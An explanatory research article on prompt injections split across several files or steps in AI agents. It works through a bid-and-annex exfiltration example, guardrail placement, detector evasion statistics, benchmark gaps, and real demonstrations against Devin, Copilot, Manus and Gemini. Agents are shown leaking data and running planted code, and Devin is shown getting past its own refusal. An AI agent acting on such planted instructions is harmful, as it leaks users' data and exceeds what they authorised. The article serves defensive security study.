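# Prompt injection spread across several files or steps in document-processing AI agents

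## How agents read documents and how an attack can be split across them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are software functions that can, for example, open a file, search an index or send an email. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a loop in which the model plans, acts through a tool, stores and retrieves information in a memory, and plans again based on the results. Many organisations use such agents to process documents written by outsiders, such as invoices, job applications and contracts.

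In a prompt injection attack, someone gets the model to treat their text as an instruction to follow. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, typing into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content the agent will read, to make it do something its user did not ask for, and the user is usually the victim. SC Media reported that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, kept prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language-model applications.

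The simplest indirect injection puts its whole request in one file. An attacker can also split the request across several files or have it take effect over a series of actions. Many security checks examine one file at a time. Whether a split request gets past checks that would stop it in one piece is a narrower question than whether agents are vulnerable, and the answer depends on what each check receives and when.

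### A file's path through an agent

Suppose a buyer puts five supplier bids in a folder and asks an agent to compare prices and delivery dates and write a summary. The agent can open files and send email.

Software first converts each file into something the model can process, and the result depends on the file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API extracts both text and page images from a PDF when the model has vision, but only text from word-processor files, slides and code. It uses a separate procedure for spreadsheets. Anthropic also supplies an image of every PDF page along with the page's text. A filter that checks only extracted text therefore misses the page images that the model receives.

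The converted material then enters the context window, the stretch of text and images that the model can take into account at one time. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages and stored memories). The model is supposed to follow s and u and treat d as information. According to their summary of several vendors' rules, uploaded files have no authority. But the model processes all of this as tokens in one context, and any of those tokens can in principle influence its next action, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

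Long files may not enter the context in full. ChatGPT Enterprise both places file text directly in the context and searches a private index. When a document is too large for the context window, OpenAI's GPT-series models run one search per user prompt, so a sentence deep in an annex reaches the model only if that search returns it.

With the request and the first bid in context, the model chooses a tool call, perhaps to open the second bid. The result comes back as a new data segment, and the model runs again. It may also write notes, such as a supplier's name and delivery time, and later steps may use these notes instead of the original file. An outsider's text can therefore reappear in the agent's own words. Finally, the agent produces its output, here the summary, and possibly a side effect such as a sent email.

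A guardrail is any check outside the agent's own judgement that blocks, cleans or flags inputs or actions. Vendors let developers place guardrails at several points. Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan user input, tool calls, tool responses and the agent's final output. OpenAI provides input, output and tool guardrails, and can pause a run for a person to approve a cancellation or a shell command. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on running agents, has eight such points, including one just before each model call that covers the full context.

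For a divided attack, what matters is how much of the material each check receives:

| Where the check sits | What it receives | In the bid comparison |
|---|---|---|
| On each file | One document or one tool result | A single bid |
| On the whole context | Everything the model is about to process | The request, the notes and every bid opened so far |
| On each action | A tool's name and arguments, sometimes with a history | An email's recipient and text |

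Prompt Shields, a detection service from Microsoft, is close to the per-file check in the top row. An application submits a user prompt and a list of documents, and the service returns a true-or-false verdict for each document but none for the documents as a group. This format doesn't show how the classifier works internally. The service also accepts at most five documents per request, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, so a folder of twenty bids must be split across at least four requests. A guard model tested in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, is a clearer example of a per-file check. It receives each untrusted observation with a yes-or-no question about whether the text tries to override instructions, and software replaces any flagged observation with a fixed placeholder.

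Running a check later does not automatically give it more context. Microsoft's engineers complain that classifiers "often only see isolated text", without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has accumulated. Under their specification, each check depends on a snapshot that the surrounding software passes in. If the snapshot leaves out the files the agent has opened, a check on an outgoing email cannot use them.

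### One payload or several

Suppose one of the bidders wants to learn its competitors' prices. It submits a bid that names a contact person as the evaluation coordinator and gives their email address. It also submits a separate annex, which mentions that comparison summaries go to the evaluation coordinator. Each file may look harmless alone, because bids are full of contact details and the annex contains no address. But an agent that combines them may email the bidder the summary, which includes competitors' prices. In the single-file version of this attack, the bid itself tells the agent to send the summary to that address.

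A strict filter might still flag the split version, because a sentence about where summaries go is a kind of instruction. Whether the sentence is an attack also depends on what the buyer asked for. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that a line telling the reader to send a report somewhere is only content if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. If the buyer had told the agent to follow the distribution rules in the tender papers, no check could determine from the text of the files alone whether the sentence was an attack.

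Here, a payload is one piece of attacker-written text placed in one input. Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine two-way dimensions, one of which, fragmentation, separates single-payload from multi-payload attacks. In a single-payload attack, one payload specifies the complete attack. A multi-payload attack requires complementary instructions or data from several payloads, which the agent may encounter together or across successive interactions. The bid and its annex form a multi-payload attack because the routing sentence and the address are useless without each other.

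The payload count is the number of inputs the attacker supplies, regardless of how many actions follow. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that a user has asked to investigate a software issue. In their single-payload case, one webpage contains instructions to serve the agent's workspace files from a local web server, open that server to the internet and send the attacker the link. In the multi-payload case, the first page contains only the instructions to start the local server and visit a second page, which contains the remaining instructions. The agent does nearly the same things, but the attack now needs two payloads. The second page counts separately even though the agent fetches it without further action by the attacker. Chang and colleagues based this case on a published attack on the coding agent Devin, the only multi-payload attack among the six real-world cases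 they classify.

A multi-file attack needs payloads from two or more inputs, while a multi-step attack takes effect over several actions, turns or sessions. An attack can be one without being the other, and "layered injection" covers both. The distinction is useful because the number of payloads and the number of steps affect different guardrails. If an attack has a single payload, one file contains the whole attack, and a per-file check has a fair chance of finding it, however many actions follow. Neither the bid nor the annex contains the whole attack, but together they cause an email to an outside address, which is a conspicuous event for a check on actions to examine.

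Splitting a prompt inside a single file is an older idea. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes a "Payload Splitting" scenario in which a job applicant uploads a résumé with a malicious prompt broken into pieces. The model that evaluates the candidate combines the pieces and recommends the applicant regardless of what the résumé actually contains. This works against filters that look for a suspicious phrase in one place, but a check that reads the whole résumé receives every piece. Damianakis and Psounis class this kind of fragmentation as obfuscation, along with encoding an instruction or translating it into another language. They also use "payload" more narrowly, for only the words that state the attacker's request, so a count of payloads in their sense would not match Chang and colleagues' count.

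Chang and colleagues describe a related attack, the "Mosaic Prompt", in which a malicious user asks a model for several harmless-looking components in separate interactions and assembles the answers outside the system. The multi-file attacker instead has to rely on the agent to assemble the pieces during a task that its user authorised.

### Safe files in an unsafe folder

A folder of individually safe files can still be unsafe, so checking files one by one can miss an attack. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal account of why safe parts can form an unsafe whole. The paper is about the capabilities of AI systems, so applying its result to documents is an analogy, but the same reasoning holds.

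Take a set of items and some rules of the form "the items in S together produce T". Write cl(A), the closure of A, for everything obtainable from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Let F be the set of forbidden outcomes, and call A safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Then:

Let cl(A) be the pieces of text in A together with everything an agent can reach from them, and let F be the set of forbidden outcomes. If the agent can't reach a forbidden outcome from a set of pieces, it can't reach one from any subset of them. That is, if A ⊆ B and cl(B) ∩ F = ∅, then cl(A) ∩ F = ∅. But pieces that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose an attack is split into u₁ and u₂, with F = {f} and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which contains the forbidden outcome.

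The first line means that every part of a safe whole is safe. The rest is a counterexample to the converse. In this example, u₁ is the contact's address, u₂ is the sentence about where summaries go, and f is the email to the bidder. The two files are unsafe together, although each is safe alone. This requires at least three items and a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had a single input, anything reachable from the pair would also be reachable from one of the files alone.

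Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians know the same failure from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless privileges combine into a dangerous one. A better classifier does not solve the problem if it receives u₁ alone, because u₁ alone is harmless. A per-file check can stop the attack only by rejecting ordinary material of the same kind, which in the example means bids that list a contact.

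In Spera's setting, a check on the whole folder could find dangerous combinations by comparing each new combination with a list of the minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one item is removed. The comparison is quick, but deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. With documents, the difficulty arises before anyone can build the list, because the rules that make a combination unsafe depend on how a model reads ordinary language, and nobody can write them all down.

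The first line of the notation also assumes that the closure is monotone, meaning that adding an item never takes anything out of reach. Language models do not behave like that. An injected instruction that would hijack an agent on its own may fail when the folder also holds the company's policy on external email, or when the model's attention is divided among thirty other files. A folder can therefore be safe in practice even though it contains a file that would be dangerous alone. The counterexample does not show that a particular agent will apply the rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}, because an agent may read both files and never connect them.

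### Reasons it might work, and reasons it might not

Four hypotheses would explain an advantage for the split version.

- No single file looks malicious. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of whether agents can reassemble an injection from fragments, makes this a design requirement: each fragment must seem benign or incomplete alone, and the two together must amount to the attacker's objective. Chang and colleagues expect defences that inspect or sanitise inputs independently to miss attacks of this kind.
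- Long text hides the parts. The fragments in *Divide and Inject* sit inside a very long body of filler. Length can hide a complete instruction as well, however, so an experiment has to give the single-file version the same filler before it credits the splitting.
- The model refuses an explicit request but carries out one that it has inferred. Training against injection may teach a model to distrust commands that appear in documents. A conclusion that the agent draws from two facts does not look like a command.
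- Checks judge each decision alone. Opening an annex, noting a coordinator's name and writing a summary are all routine, and so, in a tender, is emailing a person whom the tender papers name.

But splitting an attack also means more has to go right for the attacker, because both parts have to reach the model. A search may return the annex and miss the bid, or the agent may record only the bid's price and date in its notes and leave out the contact. If each part had a 70% chance of reaching the model, independently of the other, both would reach it in 49% of runs. The attacker also has to get text into two inputs, which is easy for a bidder who submits two documents but harder for a stranger.

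The agent must then combine the fragments, but neither the bid nor the annex contains an instruction to look for the other. The attack design in *Divide and Inject* therefore adds a cue, a closing instruction that directs the agent to find the fragments and act on them. The cue makes the agent more likely to combine them, but it is also something the guardrail can detect.

Some evidence that models have trouble joining split instructions comes from research without an attacker. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on tasks whose instructions arrived either complete in one message or in pieces over several turns. Average performance dropped by 30–40% when the instructions came in pieces, and strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, declined as much as small ones. Letting models reason for longer did not fix the problem. A control condition,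 in which the models received all the pieces in one message, ruled out information lost in splitting the instructions as the cause.

How far this carries over to a folder of bids is uncertain. An attack that unfolds over many turns resembles the condition in which models did badly. Two files that an agent reads into one context are arguably closer to the control, where the pieces arrived together, so models may do better with them. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Buyers want an agent that compares bids to combine facts from several documents, so progress on that legitimate task may well make the split attack easier too.

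### The comparison that would settle it

Researchers score these experiments with two measures. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the goal. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent still completes the user's own task. The measures have to be separate because one run can count towards both, as when the buyer gets a correct summary and the bidder gets a copy. A guardrail that blocked every bid would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also stop the agent from doing the buyer's task. In one small test by Chang and colleagues, two detectors both held attack success to 7.5%, but utility was 40% with one and 90% with the other.

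The test is whether the split version of a goal has a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the single-file version when the guardrail (G), target agent (M) and attacker effort (E) are the same, or ASR_split(G, M, E) > ASR_single(G, M, E).

Attacker effort is the condition that experiments most easily neglect. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises repeatedly in response to the target's behaviour, and revision makes a large difference. Chhabra and colleagues cite adaptive attacks that succeeded half the time against eight defences built to stop indirect injection. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions reached their objective, so an attacker with a hundred tries is much more likely to succeed than one with a single try. If researchers refine a split attack over many rounds and compare it with a stock single-file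 template, the difference in success rates may be due entirely to the refining.

After passing the guardrail, an attack must also get the agent to act on it. In a hypothetical example, a guardrail lets through 10% of single-file attacks and the agent obeys 60% of those, for an attack success rate of 6%. The guardrail lets through 90% of split attacks, but the agent joins the parts and acts on them in only 5% of those cases, for a success rate of 4.5%. The split version evades the guardrail nine times as often but succeeds less often overall. Running both versions with the guardrail switched off separates the two effects, since any remaining difference must come from the agent.

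Splitting an instruction across files can help an attacker only when the guardrail would have blocked the complete instruction in a single file. If the guardrail already lets most complete instructions through, the attacker has little reason to do the extra work.

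## How well guardrails stop an injection in a single file

Filters on incoming files catch many injections that read like commands, but they miss most of those that read like ordinary text. Attackers who can revise their wording get past most of the filters researchers have tested. Some recent models ignore an obvious injected command even without a filter.

### The main kinds of guardrail

The filters that need the least computation look for fixed patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the pattern rules of an open-source tool over 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides and 99% of attempts to extract data, but only 35–45% of the subtler indirect injections, which lacked the usual override keywords.

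A trained classifier is a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It estimates the probability that each input is an attack, and the surrounding software blocks the input if that probability reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless files. Meta's Prompt Guard and a classifier from the security company ProtectAI are widely used examples.

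Other filters, such as PromptArmor, ask a general-purpose language model to find injected instructions and delete them before the agent reads the file. If this succeeds, the buyer in the earlier example still gets a comparison of all five bids, whereas a classifier that blocks a bid leaves only four to compare.

Developers can also warn the agent in its prompt not to obey text in files, wrap each file in delimiters that mark where outside text begins and ends, or train the model to ignore injected instructions. These methods leave the agent to decide whether to obey an injection, so they are not strictly guardrails, but researchers test them alongside filters because they serve the same purpose.

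Warnings did best of the simple measures in *INFUSE*, which compared defences on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Attack success was 58.2% with no defence, 25.7% with delimiters and 14.3% with warnings. Paraphrasing each piece of outside text before the agent read it left the rate at 41.9% and made two of the five models more vulnerable. Two guard models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, left it at about 44%, but they are designed to detect harmful chat, so this is weak evidence about dedicated injection detectors. Warnings also raised utility by 42.4 percentage points for one Gemini model and lowered it by 16.9 for Gemma-3-12B.

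### Harmless wording in an ordinary document

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what dedicated detectors react to, using two sets of instructions. One set had harmful wording, and the other had harmless wording but still tried to take over the model's output, for example by making it answer in another language. Each detector scored every instruction twice, once alone and once inside a host document. Both sets used the same host documents, so any difference had to come from the wording or from the embedding. The table gives the mean probability of attack that each detector assigned.

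| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector that recognised indirect injection would score an instruction higher when it was embedded in someone else's document, because that placement is what makes it an indirect injection. ProtectAI-v2's score instead fell to about a seventh when the instruction was embedded. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model gave harmlessly worded instructions very low scores whether or not they were embedded.

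The innocent context caused the drop, not the length of the added text alone. Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or meaningless padding, and ProtectAI-v2's mean score was 0.007 with the document and 0.600 with the padding.

These scores do not directly measure the share of attacks that get through, which depends on the detector's threshold. In a separate test, Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for everything else. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 69% of 150 harmlessly worded injections in emails and tables, the type of attack that matters for document agents. The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed 97%. The same three detectors missed only 14%, 1% and 8% of jailbreaks, which are prompts a user types to make a model break its rules and are the attacks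 most similar to the detectors' training data.

Changing the threshold would not fix ProtectAI-v2. It already flagged 40% of the harmless documents, and when Biswas raised the threshold until only 1% were flagged, it missed at least 98% of the injections. Sending borderline files to a person would not help much either, because the missed attacks had scores close to zero.

A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, did somewhat better as a judge. It still missed about 80% of the harmlessly worded injections at its fixed threshold, but it usually gave attacks higher scores than harmless documents, so a better threshold would have caught more. Unlike the classifiers, it was vulnerable to notes telling it that the content was safe. When Biswas appended such a note to about 210 attacks, the judge missed 31 that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed.

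About two in five of all the injections succeeded against two small Qwen models, and those a detector had missed succeeded about as often as those it had caught. The study's materials were narrow, though. Its embedded inputs had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206, far shorter than a supplier's bid, and the instruction always came at the end.

A filter that receives a PDF before it is converted to plain text can also use the way the file places and draws its text as evidence of an injection. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained an instruction that text extraction would return but a reader would not see. Some of the instructions were in white or tiny type, and others lay outside the page. PromptGuard, working from extracted text alone, caught 25.2% of the injected files in the test set. A hybrid detector that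 also examined text placement and drawing missed 2 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.960, against 0.390 for PromptGuard.

The hybrid's score comes from tests on one-page synthetic files from a known generator, and no attacker was adapting to the detector. The researchers also trained a simple word-frequency classifier, which scored perfectly, but it had partly learned artificial phrases that the generator left in the text. The hybrid did worse than chance on instructions hidden as acrostics, ranking the injected file above the matching harmless file in only 42% of pairs. It looks for concealment, so it would have less evidence if the bidder wrote the instruction in normal type among the contact details.

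### The same filters on document tasks

Detection rates don't measure whether the agent would have obeyed the injection. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success directly for eight defences on 13 datasets, most of which involve answering questions about documents or summarising them. The injected requests were meant to make the model insert phishing links or advertisements, or falsely report a lapsed subscription or a system failure. The attacks targeted a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In the table, a plain request is the attacker's request with no added persuasion.

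| Defence | What it does | Success of plain request | Success of adaptive attack | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | Cleans the text | 11% | 86% | 74% |
| DataFilter | Cleans the text | 37% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | Cleans the text | 50% | 92% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | Trains the model | 4% | 21% | 58% |
| DataSentinel | Detects and blocks | 26% | 45% | 55% |
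| PromptGuard | Detects and blocks | 30% | 92% | 66% |
| PIGuard | Detects and blocks | 27% | 79% | 72% |
| Attention Tracker | Detects and blocks | 0% | 1% | 15% |

When the injection was a plain request, only PISanitizer brought the attack success rate near 10% without reducing utility. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but it blocked so many clean documents that the system became nearly useless.

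Results also change with the benchmark. PromptArmor barely helped here, but it cut attack success from 42% to 6% in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do office tasks and encounters injected text meant to divert it. That test used GPT-4o as the agent and different injected text, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a filter's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to how well it will work on a folder of bids.

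### What models do without an added filter

For *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025), Lian, Wang and colleagues uploaded Word files to seven commercial services through their ordinary web pages and asked for a summary. Each file had one openly worded instruction in the middle. The instructions were meant to make the service refuse the task, output an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website, or disparage the document.

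Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four injections. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two and Perplexity one, while ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 followed none. The test cannot separate the effect of the models' training from that of any filters the companies ran behind the web page. Kimi also responded differently to identical files, so a single pass or fail is a rough measure. The tests date from 2025, and several of the models now have successors.

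A model that resists these four instructions may still follow others. Geng and colleagues tested plain requests on ten models, using one question-answering dataset and no added defence. The requests succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 70% against GPT-5 and 83% against Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had fitted each request to its surrounding document, which may explain why these newer models did worse than ChatGPT and Claude did in the upload test.

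A small experiment from November 2026 shows that a current assistant can distinguish finely between instructions and still do extra work. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked identical on the page, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem and two requests, one for the assistant to identify itself and one involving a cryptographic signature.

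Both assistants ignored the requests about identity and signing. Both noticed that the sixth problem was not on the printed page but solved it anyway. Codex wrote on its answer sheet that it treated notes directed at an AI as content, not instructions. Howard argues that the hidden text changed the assignment, because the user had authorised answers only to the quiz that students would see.

The assistants rejected text that looked like a command to an AI but accepted text that looked like more of the user's task, which an attacker can imitate. Each assistant was run only once per version, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. Giving an extra algebra answer is also arguably a reasonable reading of "complete", and Claude told the user where the problem had come from.

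### Forty attacks and their rewritten versions

Chang and colleagues tested such an imitation more systematically. They paired each of the 40 office tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite with a randomly chosen attack and ran them on GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence and with four different ones. Two were input filters, PromptArmor and a DeBERTa classifier. The third was MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task, and the fourth was CaMeL, which plans actions separately from untrusted data and restricts tool calls. They also tested SecAlign-70B, a separate model that Meta trained to resist injection.

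Every configuration had an attack success rate of 0% on the original cases. Chang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each case so that the attack took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work without adding an action. In the bid comparison, such an attack might change the price in the summary if the user asks for a comparison. A filter would find no strange request to email someone, and a check on actions would detect only that the agent wrote the summary the buyer wanted.

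On the rewritten cases, attack success was 17.5% with no defence, 17.5% with SecAlign-70B, 20% with MELON, 7.5% with both PromptArmor and the DeBERTa classifier, and 2.5% with CaMeL. Utility under attack was 90% with PromptArmor, 40% with the DeBERTa classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL. CaMeL allowed the fewest attacks but left most of the users' tasks undone. With PromptArmor, two more attacks succeeded than with CaMeL, but the agent completed 25 more tasks.

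MELON's rate differs from the undefended rate by 2.5 percentage points, which is one case out of 40. MELON may also have been at a particular disadvantage, because a conditional attack can stay inactive when a defence removes the user's task that would trigger it.

Chang and colleagues' variants changed what each instruction asked for and when it applied, but kept it in a single payload. Rewording alone raised the number of successful attacks on the undefended agent from zero to seven. A fair test of splitting therefore needs to compare split instructions with a reworded single file, not with AgentDojo's original wording.

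### Why a zero on fixed attacks is weak evidence

The 0% attack success rate on the original cases doesn't show whether the added defences work, because the undefended model also scored 0%. Chang and colleagues had chosen GPT-5.6-Luna partly for that result. It is also weak evidence about the model itself, because there were only 40 cases. If the true success rate were 7%, 40 independent cases would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

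A larger set of fixed attacks would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still test only the wording that researchers chose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) instead studied adaptive attacks, where the attacker has the advantage of acting after the defender has settled on a method. According to Munirathinam's summary, the paper's attacks on twelve published defences reached success rates above 90%.

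Munirathinam obtained a similar result with a detector that compares text with known attacks and allows for substituted words. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of 20 after an adversary who knew its substitution rules revised the attacks. In another test, a combination of detectors caught all 20 inputs that had evaded one of its detectors. The adversary had designed those inputs to evade only that detector, so the test does not show how well the combination would catch attacks designed to evade all of its detectors.

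Geng and colleagues' adaptive attacker received feedback on the whole system. A language model rewrote the injection in several styles, then made it subtler if the defence had detected it or more forceful if the target had not followed it. PISanitizer went from stopping most attacks to stopping few, as the table above shows, and PromptGuard let 92% of attacks succeed. SecAlign++ limited the success rate to 21%, but it also reduced utility on clean documents.

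Revising an attack only to evade the detector works less well. Biswas had a language model rewrite 91 injections and kept whichever version the detector, Prompt-Guard-2, scored lowest. The detector's miss rate rose from 59% to 99%, but the share of attacks that worked on the target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%, because the target was less likely to follow the softer wording. In Biswas's larger set of unmodified injections, 23% had both evaded the same detector and worked on the same target, so the rewriting seems to have gained nothing on average. A split attack faces the same trade-off between evading the detector and working on the agent.

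Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include adaptive tests. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, took figures for coding agents from the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5. In tests with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result up to that point on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

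Low injection success rates in coding may not carry over to other work. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Reading a folder of documents differs from both tasks, so the bidder's chance against a current model could be far from either result.

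Splitting an injection helps an attacker most against a model that resists single-file injections as firmly as Fable 5 resisted attacks on coding tasks. One well-worded file often succeeds against the systems that Biswas and Geng and colleagues tested.

### How few benchmarks include divided attacks

Standard benchmarks seldom test attacks that split an instruction into parts. Chang and colleagues surveyed nine injection benchmarks and found that most focus on single-payload attacks that are visible, plainly readable and unconditional. They describe only one, StepJack, as a study of multi-payload attacks, and it targets agents that operate graphical interfaces.

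LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct submissions from a public competition, but they all belong to four attack scenarios against an email assistant. Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks for attacks that combine two properties, such as being both multi-payload and conditional. Of the 144 possible pairs, 19 appeared in none of the benchmarks. Of the 36 pairs that combine two of the less common properties, 15 were missing.

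Researchers can fill some gaps easily, for example by encoding a readable attack and leaving the rest of the test unchanged. But a multi-payload attack usually requires changes to the benchmark itself, because the agent has to read two or more attacker-controlled inputs during one task. A defence can therefore have a low attack success rate on most of the standard benchmarks without having been tested against an instruction split into two parts.

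## Demonstrations on deployed products: Devin, Microsoft 365 Copilot and others

Security researchers have hijacked several commercial agents with instructions hidden in web pages, documents and emails. The clearest example of splitting the instructions between two inputs is an attack on the coding agent Devin. Most of the other attacks put the whole instruction in one input, even when the harm came in a later conversation or spread to other files.

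### Two web pages against Devin

Devin, made by Cognition, accepts a software task through a chat message and works on it unsupervised. One of its tools opens a port on Devin's machine to the internet and returns a public address, so a user can try a website Devin is building. Devin can call this tool without anyone's approval. *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, describes how an outsider could misuse the tool.

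Chang and colleagues took their two-page example from this demonstration. The first page gets Devin to serve its files on a local server, which outsiders cannot reach, and then to open the second page. The second page gets Devin to open the server to the internet and send its public address to the attacker inside a request for an image. Anyone with the address can then browse the files.

Devin had at first refused, so Rehberger split the harmful actions across two pages to make them less obvious. This followed earlier work on browsing agents, which had suggested that an attacker can gradually steer an agent by passing it between several sites or stages. Devin then carried out the actions. Starting a local server and sharing a test site are routine in software development, but sending the address to a stranger is not, so a good filter might still have recognised the second page as an attack.

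This refusal followed by a success is as close as any of these demonstrations comes to comparing a split attack with an undivided one. It is far from a controlled test, because Rehberger doesn't report how often Devin refused or complied, and the rewrite may have changed the wording as well as the number of pages. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes a related experiment in which a GitHub issue directed Devin to an attacker's page for a supposed support tool, which was malware. Rehberger found that using the second page was "a lot more reliable" but not required, and also saw Devin follow more complex instructions directly from GitHub.

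A demonstration can show that an attack is feasible, but not how often it works. A researcher who makes 100 independent attempts at an attack with a 2% success rate has an 87% chance of at least one success to publish. The two-page attack's success rate could be that low or very high, and the version that Devin refused might have worked on another try.

Devin may also have had no guardrail for the attack to bypass. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a security company's assessment, found no input guardrails and no approval step for actions in Devin's documented default setup. If the same was true when Rehberger ran the test, the refusal came from the model, and the two pages got past the model's judgement rather than a filter. A filter on incoming pages would have had two sets of commands to inspect, but it would have much less to find in the supplier's bid and annex from the earlier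 example.

Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report a few days later but did not answer questions about a fix, and Rehberger published the post after more than 120 days. It recommends that users approve sensitive actions, such as opening a port, in a separate step outside the chat. A companion post, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, advises Cognition to restrict Devin's internet access by default and to stop the chat from displaying images from untrusted sites.

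As with Devin, researchers succeeded against Manus, another general-purpose agent, by changing their attack after a refusal, but they kept it in one input. The security company Salt Labs first emailed Manus a hidden prompt, which the agent identified as malicious and reported to the user. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers then tried different encodings of a prompt until one worked. Manus decoded the contents of a single email, ran the code inside, and warned its owner only afterwards. The code was a harmless test statement, and the flaw no longer exists.

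### One document with a delayed effect

Rehberger's attack on the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, took several steps but needed only one document. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes the document as an apparently innocuous biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction buried in the middle. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user uploads the biography and asks for a summary. Copilot writes a normal one and ends by asking whether the information was helpful.
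2. The user replies yes or no. Either answer triggers the buried instruction, and Copilot saves a false user preference in its long-term memory.
3. In a later conversation, the user pastes in a password. Copilot follows the saved preference and displays a web preview that loads a font from the attacker's server. The address it requests contains the password.

A per-file check receives the whole attack in step 1, so the delay hides nothing from it. The attack is harder to detect by checking later actions. When Copilot writes to its memory, the most recent message is the user's own reply. By the time the password leaks, the document belongs to an old conversation and the instruction looks like a user preference.

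Rehberger calls the technique delayed tool invocation and says it gets around Copilot's guardrails and makes the attack more reliable, but the post doesn't give success rates with and without the delay. The same talk included a document that contained a direct instruction for Copilot to save false facts about the user, and the wording Rehberger quotes from it has no trigger.

Microsoft reported a fix for the memory flaw on 6 December 2025 and closed the font channel on 5 March 2026. Rehberger also attacked the consumer version of Copilot with an uploaded file whose instructions were meant to take effect after the user replied. When he retried the attack a few weeks before the talk, Copilot consistently blocked the file, probably because Microsoft had added input filters. If so, checking one file was enough to stop a multi-step attack, at least with wording that Microsoft had already received.

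Microsoft (2026) has since described a version in which a user opens a shared document and an unrelated message triggers the document's instructions days later. The company's classifiers now inspect content for injections when Copilot saves a memory, which gives Microsoft a second chance to catch an instruction that its filters missed in the document.

An attack on Google's Gemini similarly used a single payload, placed in a calendar invitation, to trigger several actions. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that the instruction had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then copied a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in many company setups, and gave the user a harmless answer. Miggo Security found the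 flaw, and Google has fixed it.

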